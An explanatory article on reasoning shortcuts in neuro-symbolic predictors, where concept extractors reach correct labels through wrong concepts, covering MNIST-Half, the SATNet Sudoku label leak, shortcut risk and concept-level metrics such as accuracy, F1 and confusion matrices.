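# Measuring concept quality separately from label accuracy in neuro-symbolic systems

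## What are the labels and the concepts of a neuro-symbolic system?

Neuro-symbolic (NeSy) artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. Neural networks work well on photographs and handwriting, but their outputs may violate a traffic law or the rules of arithmetic. A logic program follows its rules but can't take a photograph as input. In a NeSy predictor, the neural part, called the concept extractor, maps the input to concepts, which are properties that people have names for, such as the value of a digit or the presence of a pedestrian. Fixed rules, called the knowledge (K), then turn the concepts into a label, the final output that the user wants.

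A neuro-symbolic predictor can produce the right label from the wrong concepts. Label accuracy, the usual score, does not measure whether the concepts are correct, so researchers have developed separate measures for them.

### Adding two handwritten digits

The standard example comes from *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a programming language for such systems. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The two digit values are the concepts, and their sum, a number from 0 to 18, is the label. The extractor is a small convolutional network that takes one image at a time and outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The knowledge is a one-line rule that the label is the sum of the two digits.

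Each training example consists of two digit images and the sum of the digits, for instance images of a 3 and a 5 with the number 8, but doesn't label the individual digits. The error in the predicted sum passes back through the addition rule into the network, which has to learn to recognize the digits from that signal alone. This is the usual training setting for NeSy predictors, where only the labels are supervised. The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the expense of annotating every concept. A driving dataset, for example, needs one action per image as its label, but its concepts may include twenty or so yes-or-no facts about each scene.

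### The predictor formula

A probabilistic NeSy predictor computes the probability of a label as

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c; K)\; p(c \mid x)$$

- *x* is the input, here the pair of images, and *y* is a label, here a possible sum.
- *c* is a concept vector, one complete assignment of values to all concepts, such as (3, 5). The sum runs over every possible vector, which makes 100 terms for two digits.
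- *p(c | x)* is the probability that the extractor gives to that vector. In digit addition it is the probability of the first digit times the probability of the second.
- *p(y | c; K)* is the probability of the label once the concepts are fixed. In digit addition it is 1 if the two digits add up to *y*, and 0 otherwise.

Some rules allow several labels for the same concepts. For example, the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop" allows both stopping and going when there is neither. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version of the formula that divides the probability equally among the permitted labels, so stopping and going each get one half.

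Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5. For the first image, the extractor assigns probability 0.6 to the digit 3 and 0.4 to the digit 4. For the second, it assigns 0.7 to 5 and 0.3 to 4. Four concept vectors then have a probability above zero: (3, 5) with 0.42, (4, 5) with 0.28, (3, 4) with 0.18 and (4, 4) with 0.12. The digits in (3, 5) and (4, 4) add up to 8, so the predicted probability of the label 8 is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. Training pushes this number towards 1, which it reaches if the extractor assigns probability 1 to either (3, 5) or (4, 4). On this example alone, the correct reading is favoured only by its higher starting probability.

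### Three ways to use the rules, and one way to do without them

DeepProbLog (DPL) uses the formula unchanged in both training and inference. A label gets probability zero if the rules exclude it under every concept vector to which the extractor gives nonzero probability. The number of terms in the sum grows exponentially with the number of concepts, so DPL compiles the rules into a more compact structure to keep the calculation manageable. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, about 0.62 in the example above.

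Semantic Loss (SL) turns the rules into a penalty. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define it as the negative logarithm of the probability that values drawn from the network's output satisfy the constraint. They add it, with a weight, to the network's existing loss. In the NeSy version, the network outputs both concepts and labels, and the penalty grows as the concepts move further from what the rules require for the correct label. For the two digits above, the penalty is again 0.62. After training, the network predicts the label directly without using the rules, so SL takes little compute to run, but new predictions are not guaranteed to comply with K.

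Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and "and" and "or" with arithmetic operations (*Logic Tensor Networks*, 2020). For addition, the constraint is that the two images show some pair of digits that adds up to the label. *logLTN* (2023) states the same constraint for two-digit numbers, again with the sum as the only training label. If "and" is a product and "or" is *a + b − ab*, the example gives a truth degree of 0.42 + 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.49. This is lower than the probability of 0.54 because the fuzzy calculation ignores the fact that an image pair cannot be both (3, 5) and (4, 4). Other fuzzy operators give other values. Training raises the average truth degree. To make a prediction, LTN takes the most probable concept vector and picks the label that best satisfies the rules.

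These differences matter only while the extractor is uncertain. Marconato and colleagues point out in the 2026 overview that the frameworks agree once the extractor puts all its probability on a single concept vector. For example, if it puts all its probability on (2, 3), every framework gives 5, whether or not the images show a 2 and a 3.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the same two-step structure but is given no rules. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write it as *f(g(x))* in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, where *g* predicts named concepts and *f* computes the label from them. In their bird-identification task, *f* is a single learned linear layer that maps 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to one of 200 species. Annotated concepts, rather than rules, train the CBM's "black wings" unit to represent black wings. In joint training, the loss is the label error plus a weighted concept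 error. A NeSy predictor, by contrast, starts with rules but usually has no concept labels.

### A pedestrian read as a red light

A car must decide from a dashcam image whether to stop or go. The concepts are the presence of a pedestrian and the presence of a red light, and the rule is that the car stops if and only if at least one is present. Suppose the extractor reports a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian.

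| True concepts | Correct action | Predicted concepts | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | go | neither | go |
| red light | stop | red light | stop |
| pedestrian | stop | red light | stop |
| pedestrian and red light | stop | red light | stop |

The model predicts the right action in every row but misses the pedestrian in both rows that contain one. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a model predicts correct labels that are consistent with the knowledge but predicts the concepts wrongly. The table already contains every combination of the two concepts, so the labels of more images of the same kind would not expose the error.

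Marconato and colleagues (2023) formally define a shortcut as a concept distribution that reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training labels but does not match the true concepts. This definition excludes ordinary mistakes. An extractor that mistakes some untidy 7s for 1s will get some sums wrong, and more data or longer training can fix it. The driving model above already has the best possible score on its training objective, so optimizing that objective does not push it toward the true concepts.

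### The concept map

The concept map, written α, summarizes what an extractor has learned by listing the combination of concept values it predicts for each combination of true values. If *g* is the true combination and *c* is the predicted one, then α(*g*) = *c*. With the pedestrian first and the red light second, the third row of the table becomes α(1, 0) = (0, 1). The intended map is the identity, which sends every combination to itself.

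The map α assumes that the extractor gives the same output for all images with the same true concepts. Real extractors' outputs can vary across such images, so the overview by Marconato and colleagues defines α(*g*) as the mean of the extractor's output distribution over all inputs whose true concepts are *g*. If the model splits its probability between "red light" and "pedestrian" for images of a pedestrian, α does too.

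For a map without such wavering, write β for the function that the rules define from concepts to labels. A map α other than the identity is a reasoning shortcut if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$$

for every *g* that occurs in the training data. In words, the rules give the same label for the predicted concepts as for the true ones. The restriction to the training data matters. Take an addition task with only two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The map that sends 2 to 4, 3 to 1, 4 to 3 and 5 to 6 satisfies both, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Add the training pair 2 + 4 = 6 and this map fails, because it yields 4 + 3 = 7.

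Maps can also merge values. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a weaker form of digit addition with three images, which requires only that the first two predicted digits add up to the third. An extractor that outputs 0 for every image meets this requirement. Ordinary digit addition rules out this solution because the sums are known, and 0 + 0 doesn't match a known sum of 8, for example.

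The driving rule is symmetric. "Pedestrian or red light" means the same as "red light or pedestrian", so a model that swaps the two concepts throughout also gets every action right. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind and gives an addition problem in which two digits can trade places without violating any constraint.

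### Why the concepts need to be right

The 2026 overview acknowledges that a shortcut is acceptable to someone who only wants correct actions on familiar roads. The reasons to care about concepts come from other uses of the model.

- **Explanation:** a car that stops for a pedestrian and reports a red light gives its passengers or an accident investigator a false account of its decision.
- **Reuse under other rules:** if engineers move the extractor into an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when a pedestrian is in the road.
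- **Formal verification:** a mathematical proof that the car always stops for pedestrians relies on the extractor to define "pedestrian", so with the wrong concept it proves something about other scenes.

Reuse was part of the appeal from the start. Manhaeve and colleagues presented their digit network as a component for any task involving digits, which requires the network to classify an image of a 3 as a 3.

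### Where the true concept values come from

To check a system's concepts, an evaluator needs to know the true ones. For digit tasks, MNIST already labels each image with the digit it shows. For synthetic tasks, a program chooses the concept values and then draws an image to match, so the true values are known. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a suite of tasks and metrics that includes several such generators, as well as real dashcam images with concept annotations.

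In the standard NeSy setting, these annotations are not used in training. The predictor learns from inputs and labels, and the evaluator compares its concepts with the annotations afterwards. CBMs are the exception in the rsbench experiments. Bortolotti and colleagues gave them a small number of annotated examples, only 20 on one of the tasks, because a CBM with no concept supervision would amount to an ordinary neural network. The CBMs' concept scores therefore benefit from supervision that DPL and LTN did not receive in the same experiments.

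Annotations of real images can be wrong too. Koh and colleagues used knee x-rays whose concepts radiologists had assessed image by image, but the attributes in their bird dataset were noisy, so they replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having black wings, and an extractor that correctly reports a pale-winged crow is marked wrong.

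## Why did reporting only label accuracy hide wrong concepts?

Any concept map that preserves the labels on the training data gets the same training score as the intended one. The predictor sums over all concept vectors, so two extractors that lead to the same label probabilities have the same likelihood, even if they predict different concepts.

Suppose the true concepts always determine the label. An extractor that reads them correctly then gives every correct label probability 1, which is the best possible score. An extractor that misreads the concepts but still preserves the labels gets the same score. Marconato and colleagues state in their overview that both kinds of extractor, and no others, reach this maximum. Held-out test images of the same kind don't distinguish between the two, because both label every new image correctly.

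### Several perfect solutions to MNIST-Half

MNIST-Half, one of the tasks with guaranteed shortcuts in Bortolotti and colleagues' rsbench, uses the digits 0 to 4 and only four training sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Suppose a single extractor reads each image separately, so it reads a 2 the same way whether a 3 or a 4 is next to it. Each sum then constrains how the extractor can read the digits in it.

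- **0 + 0 = 0:** twice the reading of 0 must be 0, so the extractor reads 0 as 0.
- **0 + 1 = 1:** since 0 is read as 0, the extractor must read 1 as 1.
- **2 + 3 = 5:** if the extractor reads 2 as some value *a*, it must read 3 as 5 − *a*.
- **2 + 4 = 6:** it must also read 4 as 6 − *a*.

No equation is left to determine *a*. The only remaining limit is the range of values that the extractor can output.

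| *a* | 2 read as | 3 read as | 4 read as | Possible with outputs 0 to 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | no |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | yes (the intended solution) |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | no |

An extractor with five outputs has three perfect solutions. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) gives the same number for this task. An ordinary digit network with ten outputs has six. All six get the four sums right, but five of them misread every 2, 3 and 4. Adding one training sum, such as 0 + 2 = 2 or 3 + 4 = 7, would force *a* to be 2, but adding more images of the original four pairs would not, no matter how many.

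*A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning* (He and Li, 2025) generalizes this reasoning. It treats the training data and the rules as a constraint problem and shows that a task is learnable if and only if the problem has a single solution. If there are several solutions, how large the concept error can remain as the data grow depends on how much they disagree. In MNIST-Half, the solutions agree on 0 and 1, so only the readings of 2, 3 and 4 are ambiguous.

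Training discourages the extractor from expressing that doubt, although doing so would help. Suppose it gives each image of a 2 or a 3 a probability of 0.5 for the value 2 and 0.5 for the value 3. Because it reads the images separately, the four possible pairs get 0.25 each. Only (2, 3) and (3, 2) add up to 5, so the correct sum gets probability 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. An extractor that commits fully to *a* = 2 or to *a* = 3 has a loss of 0. Training therefore favours full confidence in one solution, whether or not it is the right one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* cites a similar 2025 result, that frameworks that treat concepts as independent cannot represent uncertainty about combinations of them, which makes shortcuts harder to detect from the model's own uncertainty.

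### Shortcut risk

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, proposed a number for the gap between the two kinds of error. Their shortcut risk is the concept risk minus the label risk:

$$R_s = R_C - R_Y$$

- *R_C* is the average of −ln *p*(*g* | *x*), where *p*(*g* | *x*) is the probability that the extractor gives to the true concept vector.
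- *R_Y* is the average of −ln *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the whole predictor gives to the correct label. Yang and colleagues compute this part on the training set.

For the pair 2 + 3, an extractor close to the solution *a* = 3 reads the 2 as a 3 and the 3 as a 2, each with probability 1 − δ, and reads each digit correctly with a small probability δ. The probability of the correct sum is (1 − δ)² + δ², since the swapped digits and the true digits both add up to 5, but the probability of the true digits is only δ².

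| δ | Probability of the correct sum | Label loss | Concept loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 4.61 | 4.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.9802 | 0.02 | 9.21 | 9.19 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 13.82 | 13.81 |

As training goes on, the label loss falls and the concept loss rises. Guessing uniformly among the 100 possible digit pairs would give a concept loss of 4.61, and by the second row the trained extractor's concept loss is twice that. As δ goes to 0, the label loss goes to 0 and the concept loss goes to infinity. Yang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the extractor can be any function and the knowledge is not strict enough, in a sense they define. The shortcut risk then has no upper limit, even when the label risk is zero.

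The risk is infinite partly because it uses a logarithm. If the extractor gives probability 0 to the true concepts of even one kind of image, the average becomes infinite, so the risk measures confident error and doesn't measure how many concepts are wrong. The theorem also describes the worst extractor that fits the labels rather than the one training will find. Yang and colleagues get finite bounds by restricting the extractor. They either cap the ratio between its largest and smallest probabilities or assume that pre-training on annotated data has already made wrong concepts improbable.

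Their measure of strictness, knowledge complexity, is the number of concept vectors that the rules exclude for each label, averaged over the labels in the data. It doesn't depend on how long or difficult the rules are. Suppose a driving rule uses three yes-or-no concepts: green light, red light and pedestrian. The car may go if there is a green light and neither a red light nor a pedestrian, and otherwise it must stop. Of the eight concept vectors, one leads to "go" and seven lead to "stop", so "go" excludes seven vectors and "stop" excludes one.

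If half of the images have the label "go", the knowledge complexity is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4. If only a fifth do, it is 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.2. The complexity reaches its maximum of 7, one less than the number of vectors, only if every label leaves a single vector possible. The theorem applies whenever the complexity is below that maximum. Here it applies to any dataset with at least one "stop" image, because "stop" leaves seven vectors possible.

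The measure depends on both the data and the rules, and Yang and colleagues give an example of each. If two digits sum to 0, both must be 0, but a sum of 1 doesn't by itself show which image is the 0. If the rule is "A or B" and the label is false, both A and B must be false. If the rule is "exactly one of A and B" and the label is false, they could also both be true.

### Why a good score on sums looked sufficient

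Ordinary digit addition, the field's standard test, hardly has this problem. As Takemura and Inoue note, its training data cover all pairs of digits, including doubles such as 3 + 3. An extractor that reads both images the same way can get 6 only by reading each as 3. MNIST-Half, by contrast, contains only one double, 0 + 0.

The overview by Marconato and colleagues reports a general guarantee for such tasks. It holds when one extractor handles each of *k* images separately and the rules give different labels to different repeated values, such as (2, 2) and (3, 3). Small label error then implies small concept error, but the bound on concept error shrinks only as the *k*-th root of the label error. For two digits, a label error of 0.01 corresponds to a concept error bound on the order of 0.1. In full digit addition, an accurate sum is therefore fair evidence of accurate digits. The inference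 fails when pairs are missing or the rule is an "or", and label accuracy alone doesn't show whether it holds.

The same overview lists the 2018 and 2021 DeepProbLog papers among the studies in which predictors trained in the usual way learned shortcuts. It also gives a reason people trusted the concepts anyway. In an ordinary logic program, a symbol named "red light" means a red light because the programmer uses it that way throughout. In a NeSy predictor, the programmer writes the rule but the network determines when the symbol is true, and the name does not constrain the network's output.

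Concept scores were also hard to obtain with the available data. Bortolotti and colleagues observe that existing datasets with annotated concepts, such as the bird photographs in CUB200, lacked rules to reason with, while benchmarks for learning and reasoning did not account for shortcuts.

### SATNet and visual Sudoku

A system for solving Sudoku puzzles illustrates how much a final score can fail to show. *SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) presented a neural-network layer that learns logical rules from examples. The layer approximately solves MAXSAT problems, in which a solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy as many conditions as possible. Training adjusts the conditions. Unlike DPL or LTN, SATNet starts without any rules. It learned to solve 98.3% of the test puzzles when they were given as numbers. Wang and colleagues also placed a convolutional network in front of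 the layer and gave the combined system puzzles as images of handwritten digits. They described the learning as "minimally supervised".

In this visual version, each puzzle consisted of 81 MNIST images, with a 0 for every empty cell. SATNet trained on 9,000 puzzles and solved 63.2% of 1,000 test puzzles. Its developers compared this with a theoretical ceiling of 74.8%, which is the chance that a digit network with 99.2% accuracy on MNIST reads all the filled cells of a puzzle correctly (0.992^36.2, since a puzzle has 36.2 filled cells on average). Compared with that ceiling, the result suggested that SATNet had learned both to read digits and to play Sudoku. The paper received an honourable mention for best paper at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning.

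In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023, first published in 2020), Chang, Flokas and colleagues found from the released code that the training had accidentally supplied digit labels. SATNet represents a grid with 729 true-or-false variables, nine for each cell. The filled cells provide some of the values, and SATNet infers the rest. However, the training loss compared all 729 variables with the solved grid, including those for the filled cells.

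Comparing the filled cells with the solution is harmless when the input is numbers. SATNet copies those cells unchanged, so they match the solution and add nothing to the loss. When the input is images, the filled cells contain the digit network's predictions, and the comparison gives the network the correct label for each image. With an average of 36.2 filled cells per puzzle, the 9,000 training puzzles provided about 326,000 digit labels.

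Chang and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten random seeds, first with the original loss and then with a mask that removed the filled cells from the loss.

| Input and loss | Training puzzles solved | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, original loss | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| Numbers, masked loss | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| Images, original loss | 18.5% | 11.9% |
| Images, masked loss | 0.0% | 0.0% |

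The mask made no difference to puzzles given as numbers. On images, SATNet without the leaked labels solved no puzzles, and its digit network never did better than chance. Even with the leak, the average was far below the published 63.2%, because eight of the ten seeds failed completely. The other two solved 93.2% and 91.7% of the training puzzles, close to the published training figure of 93.6%, so the original result looks like a successful run of a method that usually fails.

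Chang and colleagues plotted digit accuracy and puzzle accuracy during training for the successful runs. For the first few passes through the data, puzzle accuracy stayed at zero while the network learned digits from the leaked labels, which is ordinary supervised digit recognition. Puzzle accuracy started to rise only after the network could read digits reasonably well.

Marconato and colleagues cite this case in the overview as an early observation of reasoning shortcuts, but it doesn't meet their definition, because labels and concepts succeeded or failed together. With the leak, the successful runs read the digits well and solved the puzzles. Without it, SATNet failed at both, and the label score of 0% made the failure obvious. The mistake was about supervision, because SATNet had not learned the digits from solved puzzles alone. Inspecting the loss exposed this. Measuring concept accuracy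 at the end of a successful run would not have, because the network did read digits correctly.

As with a shortcut, the final score fit more than one account of what the digit network had learned, and people accepted the most favourable one. Chang and colleagues proposed a simple test for future systems, in which a network assigns a digit image to one of ten internal variables and SATNet must learn to connect these variables to ten outputs. Some settings did no better than chance, and the best reached 99%. These scores also measure only label accuracy, so a system gets the answer right if the network assigns every 3 to the fifth variable and SATNet connects that variable to the output 3. This is harmless here because the internal variables have no prescribed meaning, but under fixed rules that treat the fifth variable as the digit 5, the same assignment would be a wrong concept.

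The failure was not inherent in SATNet either. *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) adds a pre-training stage that learns from the images without labels, and reports full accuracy in a setup that prevents any leak.

### Satisfying a rule without learning the concept

Neither label accuracy nor a high rate of rule compliance can show that DPL's concepts are correct. NeSy predictors are designed to produce outputs that obey the rules, and DPL does this by using the rules to derive its label from the predicted concepts. The label is therefore consistent with the concepts even if every concept is wrong.

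When a framework uses rules as a training signal, a model can also satisfy a rule by never predicting its premise. A rule of the form "if P, then Q" is violated only when P is true and Q is false, so a model that never predicts P never violates it. Takemura and Inoue tested this on handwritten digits. They removed all labels for the digit 6 and replaced them with a rule: if an image looks like a 9 after a half turn, the original image is a 6. A model can satisfy this rule by learning to recognize 6s or by no longer recognizing 9s in rotated images. The table gives their results on MNIST, averaged over ten runs. It includes two other NeSy frameworks, DeepStochLog, which is based on stochastic grammars, and NeurASP, which is based on a logic solver.

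| System | Accuracy over all digits | Rotated 6 not read as 9 | 6 read as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without the rule | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| DPL | 87.2% | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| NeurASP | 87.6% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| SL | 76.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| LTN | 60.5% | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

A prediction complies with the rule if it meets the condition in either of the last two columns. SL complied on every image but recognized no 6s. DeepStochLog complied on at least 97.7% of images and recognized nearly all the 6s. Their compliance rates are almost the same, although only DeepStochLog had learned the concept. According to Takemura and Inoue, SL moved probability away from 9 and spread it over the other digits without concentrating it on any one of them.

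Overall accuracy also hides the problem. DPL scored 87.2%, as a mediocre digit classifier might, even though it missed the 6 entirely. The two systems that did learn the 6 on MNIST were much weaker on USPS, a second collection of handwritten digits, where DeepStochLog recognized 56.6% of the 6s and Takemura and Inoue's own method recognized 42.4%.

### How papers came to score concepts

Two papers from 2023 stated the problem in general terms. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* studied predictors that learn several tasks in sequence and must reuse concepts from earlier tasks in later ones. It showed that DPL can learn shortcuts and argued that the same holds for any framework whose loss neither measures concept quality nor correlates with it. A few months later, Marconato and colleagues published the analysis that formally defined shortcuts. They traced shortcuts to four causes: the rules,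 the training data, the loss and the architecture of the extractor. In their experiments, shortcuts appeared in both synthetic and real tasks, and no remedy worked in every case.

Under this definition, a shortcut has the best possible label likelihood, so reporting accurate labels can no longer rule one out. Researchers have to show that the task has only one solution or measure the concepts. Yang and colleagues followed in 2024 with shortcut risk, and computing it requires the true concept values.

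In the same year, Bortolotti and colleagues made the measurement much easier with rsbench, which provides ready-made concept metrics that also work on CBMs and ordinary neural networks. By July 2026, Takemura and Inoue were using digit accuracy as their main score, reasoning that it measures concept learning directly. They also reported the two ways of satisfying their rule separately. Otherwise, SL's perfect compliance would have looked like a success.

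### When label accuracy is enough

People who use only the labels can object that they don't need what concept scores measure, and Marconato and colleagues accept this objection in the overview.

The strength of the objection depends on what causes the shortcut. The driving model that reports pedestrians as red lights chooses the right action for every combination of the two, so a user who needs only the action loses nothing as long as the rule stays the same. The shortcuts in MNIST-Half exist only because most pairs of digits are missing from the training data. An extractor with *a* = 3 adds all four training pairs correctly, but given a 3 and a 4, it reads 2 and 3 and answers 5 instead of 7. For a user who needs only the sum, label accuracy is enough only if the system is never given a new pair.

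## What do concept accuracy, F1 and confusion matrices show?

Given test images with annotated concepts, an evaluator can score a concept extractor like any other classifier, by comparing its predictions with the annotations. Concept accuracy, Acc(C), is the share of concept values that the extractor gets right:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(C) = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[c_{ij} = g_{ij}]$$

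Here *n* is the number of test inputs, *k* is the number of concepts per input, *c* is a predicted value and *g* is the true one. Each term is 1 if the two values agree and 0 if they don't. Marconato and colleagues report a guarantee for digit addition in which the concept error is 1 − Acc(C).

Concept F1, F1(C), starts with a separate score for each value, such as the digit 3. The score combines precision, the share of "3" predictions that are right, with recall, the share of true 3s that the extractor finds:

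$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

For the digit 3, *TP* is the number of 3s read as 3, *FP* is the number of other digits read as 3, and *FN* is the number of 3s read as something else. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all values, so a rare digit counts as much as a common one.

### Scoring a shortcut in MNIST-Half

One label-perfect solution to MNIST-Half reads 0 and 1 correctly but reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Suppose the four training pairs are equally frequent in the test data.

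| True digits | Predicted digits | Predicted sum | Digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 (right) | 2 of 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 (right) | 2 of 2 |
| 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 5 (right) | 0 of 2 |
| 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 6 (right) | 0 of 2 |

Label accuracy is 100% and concept accuracy is 4/8, or 50%. The F1 score is 1 for the digits 0 and 1. It is 0 for the digits 2, 3 and 4, because the extractor always misreads them. Macro F1 over the five digits is therefore 2/5, or 0.4.

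Concept accuracy is higher than macro F1 only because 0 is the most common digit in these pairs. If all five digits were equally frequent, accuracy would fall to 40% and macro F1 would stay at 0.4.

With the other shortcut available to it, a five-output extractor reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. Its concept accuracy is also 50%, but its macro F1 is only 0.33. Since it reads 3s as 1s, half of its "1" predictions are wrong, which lowers the F1 for the digit 1 from 1 to 0.67. Unlike accuracy, F1 thus penalizes errors for making predictions of a correctly recognized digit less reliable. The evaluator can't tell from either score which digits the extractor confuses.

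### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts every combination of true and predicted value. For the first shortcut, with one test example of each pair, it looks like this:

| True digit | Read as 0 | Read as 1 | Read as 2 | Read as 3 | Read as 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
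| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The diagonal shows the correct readings, which cover four of the eight images. Every 2 is counted in column 3 and every 3 in column 2, so the extractor has swapped these digits. The row for 4 also has its count in column 3, so the extractor merges 4 with 2. Column 4 is empty because the extractor never predicts 4, and concept collapse counts such unused values.

Dividing each row of the confusion matrix by its total gives an estimate of the concept map α for a single digit. This estimate differs slightly from α because the matrix counts only the extractor's most probable digit for each image, while α averages the extractor's probabilities.

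The matrix also distinguishes a shortcut from poor perception. An extractor might read 0 and 1 correctly but guess evenly among 2, 3 and 4 whenever it sees one of them. Its expected concept accuracy is 67%, higher than the shortcut's 50%, although it has learned less about the images. Its counts spread across three columns in each of the rows for 2, 3 and 4, and its label accuracy is only 64%.

An extractor that makes systematic errors can have concept accuracy near chance. Bortolotti and colleagues trained DPL on a task whose label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of four bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Label accuracy averaged 0.99 and concept accuracy 0.51. Guessing each bit at random would give about the same concept accuracy, but only half the labels would be right. An extractor that inverts two of the four bits and reads the other two correctly scores 50% on concepts and 100%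 on labels. A separate confusion matrix for each bit would reveal the inversion, but a matrix that pools all four bits would look like guessing.

Pooling can also hide a swap between positions. Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview that a network may use the symbols for the left digit to represent the right digit, and vice versa. Suppose such a network is tested on all 100 pairs of digits equally often and reads (3, 5) as (5, 3). In a pooled matrix, the row for 3 spreads evenly over all ten columns, because the other digit is equally likely to be any of the ten. Concept accuracy is 10%, because the network reads only doubles such as (3, 3) correctly. A matrix with whole pairs as its rows and columns would show the swap, because every (3, 5) would be in the column for (5, 3).

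Likewise, for the driving model that classifies pedestrians as red lights, the pedestrian matrix shows missed pedestrians and the red-light matrix shows false alarms, but only a joint matrix shows that the two errors occur on the same images.

Joint matrices grow quickly with the number of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts give 2,097,152 possible vectors. The rsbench code treats each vector as a binary number, so (0, 1, 1) becomes 3. It keeps rows and columns only for vectors that occur in the annotations or the predictions.

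### One concept at a time, or all at once

Acc(C), as defined above, counts each correct concept separately. A stricter version counts an input as correct only if its whole concept vector is right. Both versions give 50% for the MNIST-Half shortcut, because the shortcut gets either both digits of a pair right or both wrong.

Per-concept accuracy and whole-vector accuracy differ for the driving model. If the four combinations of pedestrian and red light are equally frequent, the model gets five of eight concept values right (62.5%) but only two of four concept vectors (50%). The gap widens with more concepts. If an extractor is right 95% of the time on each of 21 concepts and its errors are independent, it gets the whole vector right on only 34% of images. An evaluator who cares about a complete explanation of each decision needs whole-vector accuracy, while per-concept accuracy is more useful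 for someone who wants to reuse a single concept.

### Averaging over rare and common concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues use macro F1 for their digit and shape tasks. For the driving tasks they compute an F1 score for the presence of each concept and average the 21 results:

$$mF_1(C) = \frac{F_1(\text{green light}) + \dots + F_1(\text{right follow})}{21}$$

They average accuracy over the 21 concepts in the same way, but accuracy is a poor measure of how well an extractor detects rare concepts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images contain a cyclist. The first extractor below never reports a cyclist. The second finds 40 of the 50 but also reports a cyclist in 60 images that don't contain one.

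| Extractor | Cyclists found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reports a cyclist | 0 of 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Usually finds cyclists | 40 of 50 | 60 | 93% | 0.53 |

Accuracy ranks the blind extractor first because the extractor is right about all 950 images without a cyclist. F1 for presence does not count those correct answers, and it gives the extractor a score of zero.

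F1 can be misleadingly high for common concepts. If 90% of the images show a clear road and an extractor reports one every time, its accuracy is 90% and its F1 is 0.95, although it has not learned to recognize a clear road. Averaging the F1 scores for "clear" and "not clear" would lower its score to 0.47, but the same kind of averaging would raise the blind cyclist detector's score from 0 to 0.49. A published F1 for yes-or-no concepts is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states whether it averages over both values.

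A high mean F1 over 21 concepts can also hide a dangerous failure on one of them. For example, a model that scores 0.9 on twenty concepts and 0 on pedestrians has a mean of 0.86. For high-stakes tasks, the individual scores matter more than the mean.

For digits, macro F1 also depends on which values are averaged. A ten-output extractor can solve MNIST-Half by classifying 2 as 5, 3 as 0 and 4 as 1. Its macro F1 is 0.30 over the digits 0 to 4, 0.25 if the average includes the predicted 5, and 0.15 over all ten possible outputs. Its concept accuracy is 50% whichever set is used.

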